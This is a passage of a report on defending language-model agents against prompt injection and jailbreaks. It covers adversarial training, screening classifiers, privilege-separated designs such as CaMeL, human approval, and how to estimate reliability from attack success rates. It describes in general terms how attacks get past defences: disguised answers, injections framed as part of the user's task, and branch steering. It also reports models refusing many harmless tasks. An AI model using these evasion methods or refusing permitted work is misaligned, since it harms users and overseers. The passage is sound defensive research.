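The results don't show how much computing power a real attacker would need, because the researchers deliberately allowed a large amount. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the table can't be used to rank them. Even with that much computing power, the automated attacks probably weren't the strongest possible. In a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared automated search with human competitors, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, as a group, succeeded every time.

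A year later, defences for web agents did no better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents on web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a harmful page or download. Without any defence, browser agents completed the harmful action in 89.3% of runs, and agents that work from screenshots did so in 92.0%. When the attacker adapted to each defence, the defences gave no protection on average, with rates of 92.0% and 91.9%.

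Several of the same defences had reduced attack success to nearly zero on an older test whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. On the new pages, SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, held the attack success rate against browser agents to 15.9% when the attack was fixed, but the rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker adapted. The agents ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, so the best commercial agents may well do better. A hurried person might also click on some of these pop-ups.

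### Training on attacks

A developer can generate attacks, add them to the training data and train the model to respond correctly. Nasr and colleagues tested three such defences, which had mostly learned from attacks prepared in advance. New attacks got past them, much as new opponents beat the retrained Go programs. Similarly, Tamber and colleagues found that training reward models against one kind of manipulation protects them poorly against others.

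Meta-SecAlign uses DPO to train a model to prefer an answer that follows the user's request over one that obeys an injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why it failed. One is that DPO measures progress against a reference model, here the undefended model reading the same hostile text. This ties the new model to the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

Write $\ell$ for the logarithm of a model's odds of giving the right answer rather than the obedient one. The quantity inside DPO's logistic function is then

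$$z_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\big[\ell_{\text{new}}(\text{injected}) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(\text{injected})\big]$$

Chen and colleagues' method, SecPO, compares the new model with the reference model's behaviour on the same document before anyone added the injection:

$$z_{\text{SecPO}} = \beta\,\big[\ell_{\text{new}}(\text{injected}) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(\text{clean})\big]$$

In both methods, an example's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$. As an invented example, suppose that the undefended model's log-odds are 60 on the clean document and −40 on the injected one, that training has brought the new model to 10, and that $\beta = 0.1$. DPO gives $z = 5$, so the example has 0.7% of its maximum influence and training on it has nearly stopped. SecPO gives $z = -5$, so the example has 99.3% of its maximum influence and training continues until the new model prefers the right answer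 about as strongly as it would without the injection. The extra margin matters because a stronger injection could overcome a small margin.

Meta-SecAlign was also weak because it trained on simple injections. Chen and colleagues generated up to 240 injections for each training example, aimed at the model at that stage of its training, and kept the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reusing the same injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, took seven hours on eight processors.

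An adaptive attacker had 800 attempts at each of 80 cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. It succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended larger model, 78.8% against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign's method and 8.8% against the SecPO version. Performance on harmless tasks hardly changed. On a separate instruction-following test, stronger training attacks alone reduced the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective reduced it to 13.3%.

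These results are much better than those Nasr and colleagues saw, and the final attacks used a different search method from the training attacks. The training also protected against one kind of injection written into images, although it used only text examples. But the attacker still succeeded in seven of the 80 cases (8.8%). The injections that worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one test, the user's task was still completed properly in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

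The method also assumes that the surrounding software correctly marks which text the model should trust. The model is trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, including legitimate ones. Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to follow only the instructions that fit the user's request remains an open problem.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. Claude Opus 5, one of the models most resistant to injection, completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to excessive refusals. In another study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, suspect that the model associated the well-known test environment with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in real work.

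### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A classifier is a separate model, or an added component, that assesses whether an exchange is harmful and can block it. The most detailed published evidence is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other reassesses the answer as each token appears, so it can stop the answer partway through.

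Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

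An improved version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Competition participants never attacked this version, so the best evidence of security came from a different system than the evidence that added refusals and running costs were low.

The 2025 paper also compared how much preference training and classifiers each helped, using a sample of prompts from the competition. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with ordinary safety training to 14%. Adding the classifier on prompts cut this to 2%, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5%. People had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing the question, so the comparison may understate how well preference training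 works against plain requests.

Later testing found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then greatly reduced the computation needed for screening by adding a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of signals the main model already produces as it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier.

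| System | Computing cost of screening (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

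The newest system clearly adds less computing than the older pair. If the older pair added roughly 24%, as the 2025 version did, the newest system would add less than 1%. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version in the third row, using substantial effort and automated tools. The newest system may well have undiscovered ones too.

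Getting past a classifier can make the answer less useful. Two attacks that used disguised text reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. Defenders can't count on this effect, since the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks barely reduced the models' accuracy.

These classifiers cover a few subjects that most users never ask about. Screening for prompt injections is harder because the same sentence can be an attack in one application and a normal instruction in another, as *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) explains. It adds that researchers give less attention to the problems caused by blocking harmless text.

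Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and attacks on those pages then never succeeded. However, the detector's false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that use screenshots and to 76.7% for browser agents. The researchers also tested the retrained detector only against that fixed set of pages, so an attacker who adapted to it might still get through.

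Filters with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how many tasks they let agents complete. In a small comparison in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two filters each let through 7.5% of attacks, but agents completed 40% of their tasks with one and 90% with the other.

### Instructions and markers in the prompt

The easiest defences to add change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the untrusted part of the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that part. A developer can add either in an afternoon, and both use little extra computing. Other defences of this kind warn the model about attacks or show it examples of refusing them.

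Prompting defences such as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching fail because they rely on the model the attacker is trying to mislead, and nothing ensures that the model follows the markers in its prompt. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

Three different warnings gave Zhang and colleagues' web agents no protection, even against fixed attacks. In one setting, showing examples to agents that use screenshots reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 92.0% to 36.9%, but the rate rose back to 69.8% when the attacker adapted.

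Prompt defences can still be worth adding to a stronger defence. For example, Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo results all came from agents that also repeated the user's request. But a company shouldn't rely on prompt defences alone to protect anything valuable.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training, classifiers and prompt markers all make an attack on the model less likely to succeed. A company can also design the system to limit the harm a successful attack can do. The oldest principle for this is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its job requires. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent can draft orders but has no tool for sending them, no supplier's file can make it send one.

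Fixed checks work in a similar way. An ordinary program can reject any order above $50,000 or any payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. The program never interprets the hostile text, so the checks work the same however persuasive that text is.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL applies this idea to the whole agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. The software that runs the plan records where each piece of data came from and checks each action against the company's rules before carrying it out.

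For the valve order, the steps in the plan would be to open the three suppliers' files, have the quarantined model extract each price, select the lowest and draft the order. An instruction in one file to email the company's customer list would have no effect, because the plan has no step that sends email and the instruction can't add one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents where one agent assigns tasks to others. Across five models, it reduced the average success rate of injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes happened when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. The researchers then made agents pass such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read, and no attack succeeded in 949 test cases per model.

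The tests of CaMeL used fixed attacks. For a filter, such tests would be weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL depends less than a filter on how well a model judges hostile text, so an adaptive attacker should gain less against it. But it also depends on the software that runs the plan, and other researchers have found that this software sometimes loses track of data that influenced a decision indirectly.

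### How much work the restrictions cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says agents perform tasks about as well with CaMeL as without protection, but some newer tests found large drops in task completion. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models tested, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, at 2.5% compared with 17.5% for no defence, but agents using it completed only 27.5% of tasks.

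Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the agent made its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a page missing can look for it elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that case. Sometimes an agent looking for data on a particular machine or period got data for a similar one, and the plan continued with the wrong data. A maintenance team could therefore get a wrong answer even without an attack.

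Agents that operate a whole computer are harder to restrict. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for these agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and a version built on another design, Fides, added 29.6 times as many. A fake cookie notice could still mislead the agent because the extra checks could not reliably distinguish it from a real one.

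*INFUSE* (2026) tested two defences, a CaMeL-style control and Progent, on agents that type commands directly into a computer. Neither clearly reduced the success of attacks, and Progent made three of the four models with usable measurements 64% to 75% less useful. These results apply only to the study's own adaptations of the two systems. Both defences may have done poorly because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it is barely restricted.

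### Where the limit on damage stops

A fixed plan keeps hostile text from adding new actions, but the text can still influence the actions already in the plan. The expensive supplier could write a false price of $4.00 in its file, below the cheapest honest quote of $4.10. The quarantined model would report $4.00, and the plan would correctly select the lowest price it received. To prevent this, the company needs to check the price against information the supplier can't change by editing the file, such as a price the supplier has already confirmed in a contract.

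Peters-Gill and colleagues call a related problem branch steering. Suppose a plan is to pay an invoice if the delivery note looks complete and to ask a manager otherwise. Whoever writes the delivery note can influence which of the two happens. Both actions were in the plan, so CaMeL's guarantee holds, but the company may still lose money.

The protection is weakest when the user wants the agent to do what the untrusted text says. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to follow a program's documentation to install it, and a customer support agent has to act on customers' requests. The company can still limit which commands the agent runs or how much it refunds, but whoever wrote the text controls what the agent does within those limits.

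These designs also do little against jailbreaks in a simple chatbot. The harm is in the answer itself, so taking away the chatbot's tools doesn't help. Developers have to rely on training and classifiers, and both can fail.

### Why people approve too readily

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's important actions. This can stop a bad payment that every other defence missed, but it doesn't set a firm limit on the damage, because the attacker may deceive the person too.

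Almost all requests for approval are harmless. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 resulted from an attack, the reviewer would see an attack about once every 50 working days. By then, they would have learned that approving is quick and almost always right, while checking takes time and delays colleagues. For much the same reason, people in many jobs stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false.

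The reviewer also often relies on the agent's summary, and a deceived agent may repeat the expensive supplier's claim to be approved. The order may look routine, especially since the injections that worked against Chen and colleagues' model often looked like a normal part of the task.

Human approval probably works better when the system asks for it rarely and only for actions that are hard to reverse. An ordinary program, not the agent, should show the reviewer the important facts, which for a purchase include the payee, the amount and any lower quotes. This makes a bad purchase easier to spot, but a tired reviewer may still miss it.

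### Are defenders catching up?

The optimistic argument is that imperfect defences can be good enough if they make attacks take enough time or money. Davies reports that attack times rose from minutes to hours for the most heavily defended subjects, and FAR.AI estimated high costs for attacking the two strongest models. Both findings support this argument.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently but is now less so, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Cunningham and colleagues are optimistic and describe their classifiers as practical protection for commercial models.

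A second layer of defence helps only if it stops attacks that the first misses. If two defences each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, an attack gets past both only 0.25% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and larger classifier tended to make different mistakes and worked better together than either did alone. But Nasr and colleagues could still get past combinations of filters, so a company has to test its layers together.

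The pessimistic argument is that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. Nasr and colleagues' results support this, as does the fact that the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Chen and colleagues are optimistic about how much training can achieve, but they answer "We do not think so" to the question of whether prompt injection is solved.

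Attacks can also become cheaper again. Chen and colleagues' training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. But they also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 to run in full on all 80 test cases, or under $2.50 per case. They hope developers can slow this trend by having the most capable models refuse to write attacks. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, but several leading open-weight models from China did not.

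How much a single successful attack matters depends on what the attacker gains from it. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. A thief who targets a purchasing agent, however, may need only one payment. A spending limit and a list of approved accounts may then protect the company more than another small reduction in the attack success rate.

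## How can a success rate for attacks be turned into a measure of reliability?

To turn an attack success rate into a reliability figure, a company has to estimate how many attacks will arrive over a given period. The resulting figure holds only while attackers choose their attacks more or less at random. If someone finds an attack that works and reuses it, the figure can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

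### What an average leaves out

Unlike a reliability figure, average accuracy on a benchmark covers no stated period, and the test's designers choose its conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including hostile ones) and evidence that still applies to the system in use.

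The mix of work, which engineers call the operational profile, can change the result on its own. Suppose an agent handles 99% of routine invoices correctly but only 80% of unusual ones. On a test where 5% of the invoices are unusual, it scores 98%. In a department where 40% are unusual, it gets 91% right. An attacker can make every invoice unusual and pick the kinds the agent handles worst.

An attack success rate alone doesn't determine reliability, which also depends on how often the agent meets attacks. A rate of 0.2% is a small risk for an agent that meets one hostile document a year, but an agent that meets a thousand a day would obey about two of them daily.

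### How well does the formula for repeated attempts work?

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Published results for prompt injection can be used to check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's figures on an older Gray Swan test, and Anthropic published figures for the two later models on the newer test.

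| Model | Measured, one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high every time, and far too high for 100 attempts. Rounding doesn't explain the error, because even if the 0.2% for Opus 5 was really 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%.

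As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the likely reason is that attacks never succeed on some test cases and succeed early on others. Suppose that, for Opus 4.5, each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the cases and no chance on the other 37%. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. This is only weak evidence that the cases split so cleanly, since two adjustable numbers were used to match three results, but it shows how much differences between cases can affect the success rate.

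Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 shows the same thing more directly. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The risk is therefore 14 times the average for a company whose task resembles that scenario, but may be very low for one whose task resembles the other 13.

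The share of attack attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. In coding tasks, adding a filter to Claude Mythos 5 lowered the share from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The rise may well be due to chance, but a buyer should still ask for both numbers.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out a better formula for jailbreaks. They give each harmful request its own success probability $\theta$, so the expected success rate within $k$ attempts is

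$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^k\big]$$

For the same average rate, this result is never higher than the simple formula's, and the gap grows as the requests differ more. Feng and colleagues assume that the values of $\theta$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts is then roughly proportional to $N^{-a}$, where $a$ depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If half resist after 100 attempts and $a = 0.4$, about 20% will resist after 1,000.

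Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, according to the abstract (the introduction gives 1.25). A simple baseline was off by 12.04 points. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can mislead, because the order can change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but better within 15.

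Their method is also limited, because a beta distribution doesn't allow for cases where attacks never succeed. The predicted success rate therefore always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. Fitted to the first two figures for Opus 4.5, the method would predict a success rate of roughly 85% within 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%. Predicting far beyond the number of attempts made is risky with any formula.

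### What do zero successes prove?

Suppose that a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest true rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%. A tester needs about 1,500 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.2%, and about 300,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 100,000.

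These limits are too low if the attempts aren't independent. In the browser test, none of the ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards. Counting these as 1,290 independent attempts would lower the limit from 2.3% of scenarios to 0.23% of attempts. But if successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, as they did in the computer-use test, ten attempts at one scenario add little information about the others, so the 2.3% limit is safer.

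A success rate of zero also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. In a computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a success rate of zero after 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy for the model and said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, the rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. The published figures don't separate the effect of stronger attacks from changes in the model, but the zero for Opus 4.5 clearly did not predict the rate for Opus 4.6.

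### A plant that reads 10,000 documents a day

A hypothetical manufacturing plant has an agent that reads 10,000 documents a day, including orders, delivery notes and supplier emails. One in 1,000 is hostile, and the agent follows the instructions in 0.2% of the hostile ones. The 0.2% is the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, and the other numbers are invented.

The agent then reads ten hostile documents a day, and an average of 0.02 attacks succeed daily, or one every 50 days. The chance of 30 days without a successful attack is $0.998^{300}$, about 55%. This is a measure of reliability because it is defined for a specific failure, set of conditions and period. Yet 99.9998% of all the documents the agent reads cause no successful attack, which would look excellent on a benchmark.

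The least certain number is the share of hostile documents, which the plant probably can't measure. If it is one in 100, an attack succeeds every five days. The estimate may also be too pessimistic. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests let attackers practise on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with every attempt.

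The larger problem is that the calculation treats each hostile document as a new random attempt. Suppose an attacker learns which text worked, and that text works half the time when reused. If it appears in all ten hostile documents the next day, the agent will obey about five of them. This is 250 times the original estimate, although neither the model nor the number of hostile documents has changed.

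From then on, the damage depends mostly on how quickly staff notice the problem. At five successes a day, there will be five bad actions if they find it after one day and 150 if they find it after a month. Pan and colleagues therefore include the time to detect and contain a failure among their reliability measures. An attacker also doesn't have to know about the plant, because, as Anthropic notes, a single hostile text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it.

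### Why copies fail together

Engineers often make equipment more reliable by adding spares. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). But a single cause, such as a flood or a shared design fault, can disable both pumps. When such common-cause failures are possible, multiplying the two rates underestimates how often both pumps fail together.

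The usual way to allow for this is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes and hit the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. Write $c$ for this share. If two checks each miss an attack with probability $p$, both miss it with a probability of about

$$c\,p + \big((1-c)\,p\big)^2$$

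If two fully independent checks each miss $p = 0.2\%$ of attacks, four attacks in a million get past both. If just a tenth of the misses have a common cause, about 200 in a million do.

For language models, the shared portion can be much larger. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Also switching vendors made no significant further difference. These were ordinary failures, and an attacker who targets the shared model could plausibly make the overlap worse.

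Adding more models brings diminishing returns. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two.

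Voting can also fail to beat the best single model. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical-hazard statements from saved pages of the European Chemicals Agency's database. On substances with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. A majority vote failed once in 70, so it protected against the worst model but didn't clearly improve on the best. The researchers calculated that if the voting step failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. These results come from only nine substances, so they are suggestive at most.

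Shared weaknesses have a different effect on a company with many sites. Suppose 20 plants each have a 5% chance of being successfully attacked in a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one plant is hit is 64%, and the chance that all 20 are hit is negligible. If all the plants run the same model and one attack works everywhere, both chances are 5%. The expected number of plants hit is the same in both cases. With the shared model, the company is less likely to be hit in a given year, but a successful attack would stop every plant at once, leaving no other site to take over the work.

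Buying different models for different sites protects less against attackers than one might hope, because an attack that works on one model can also work on another. The 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan benchmark were chosen because they worked well across several models, so the benchmark can't show how often an ordinary attack transfers. Even on these attacks, the models' scores varied widely. A second check is more dependable if it has different weaknesses from the model, as an ordinary program that enforces a payment limit does.

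### Comparison with a safety standard

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, such as a controller that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range for the probability of a dangerous failure:

| Level | Per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
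|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The plant's agent meets ten hostile documents a day, so the second column of this table applies. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attack succeeds about once in 50 days. That is about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, some 80 times too high even for SIL 1. Looking up the per-attempt rate, $2 \times 10^{-3}$, in the first column would wrongly put the agent in the SIL 2 range.

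Neither comparison is really valid, even for an agent that performed a safety function. The numerical ranges are meant for random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate from records of many similar parts. The standard classes software faults as systematic failures. It assigns them no failure rate and instead sets rules for design, development and testing to prevent them. A successful prompt injection exploits a systematic fault, and the attacker chooses when to trigger it. Where malicious action is foreseeable, the standard calls for a separate analysis of security threats and refers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems.

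### Time, money and repeated runs

A better measure of resistance is how many attempts a system withstands before an attack succeeds. In the Opus 4.5 results, each attempt from the second to the tenth succeeded in an average of 3.9% of the remaining cases, but each later attempt succeeded in only about 0.65%. The rate dropped because earlier attempts had already broken the easy cases and left the hard ones, not because the model had become more resistant.

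Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for questions such as how long patients live after treatment, suits such data because it can include tests that ended without a successful attack. These tests still show that the system lasted at least that long. Pan and colleagues cite a study that applied survival analysis to long conversations in which a user put pressure on a model. Abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer on the next turn, and the statistical model could be used to detect the risk before the first such answer.

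A company can also compare the attacker's cost with what the attacker stands to gain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two models cost under $300 to break, while the two strongest cost an estimated $14,000 or more. A thief who hopes to steal $5,000 could afford to attack either of the cheaper two, but wouldn't spend over $14,000 on a single target. However, if a $14,000 attack works on 100 companies, it costs $140 per company, so a high cost is less reassuring for widely used products.

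Consistency also matters, because a company needs its agent to work every time. If an agent completes a task correctly on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has only a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. *The Great Pretender* (2026) applies the same test to attacks, counting one as successful only if every repeated attempt works. An attack that works half the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding on all five. The 97% figure matters more to most companies, while the 3% figure helps in judging whether an attacker could build a dependable business on the attack.

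Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made consistency part of a broader set of measures, along with robustness to small changes, predictability and safety. For each task they calculate the success rate $\hat p$ over five runs, then average

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with an average accuracy of 80% can therefore look very different. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks scores 1, and a company can learn which work to give it. An agent with an 80% chance on every task scores only 0.36.

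The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. In customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The study deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so its scores measure how well an agent handles normal variation. A company whose agent reads strangers' documents also needs attack tests.

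### How bad is a successful attack?

Risk depends on severity as well as frequency. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, but warn that a few catastrophic failures may account for most of the harm. An attack that succeeds once in 100 attempts and costs $100 has an expected cost of $1 per attempt. One that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and costs $1 million has an expected cost of $100 per attempt.

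The product can also hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues give minor violations a weight of 0.25 and severe ones a weight of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Most companies would much prefer the first agent. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would conceal rare severe failures. A company could go further by setting a separate limit for each level of severity.

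People often disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes developers who listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how serious they are and promise no action. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a common scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale resembles CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws, and rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

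An earlier draft from Anthropic, published in July, covers similar ground for cybersecurity and shows how such a scale can work. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
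- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak stays at level 0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. That would have been serious in December 2021, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0 today.

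Anthropic's scale measures danger to the world, so it is of limited use for measuring ordinary business losses. It excludes fraud without a technical hacking element, and Anthropic doesn't count extracting a model's hidden instructions as a cybersecurity risk. A company that worries about false refunds or leaked contract terms needs its own scale, perhaps based on the money lost and whether staff can reverse the action.

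### Retesting after every update

A reliability figure applies to only one version of a system. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, its prompts, its tools or its permissions, and retesting whatever it could affect. Outside testers can do some of this testing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same private benchmarks on new models as they appear. In its November 2026 reports, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

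Such a tracker can't test a company's own prompts and tools, and the company's own retest needs enough attempts to detect a change. Suppose the old attack success rate was 0.2% and the company wants to know whether an update has raised it to 1%. With 300 independent attempts, a model at 1% would fail at least once about 95% of the time, but an unchanged model would also fail at least once about 45% of the time. With 1,000 attempts and an alarm triggered when six or more attacks succeed, the test would miss the increase about 7% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

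## Where do these weaknesses already limit industrial use?

Companies and regulators already limit what language models may do with confidential data, money and machinery, partly because of the attacks described so far. The limits are loosest in offices and strictest in factories and utilities, though some of the strictest exist because models make ordinary mistakes. Most of the public evidence of these attacks comes from laboratory demonstrations and from product flaws that researchers reported before any known misuse; attacks with documented victims are much rarer.

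### EchoLeak and the office assistant

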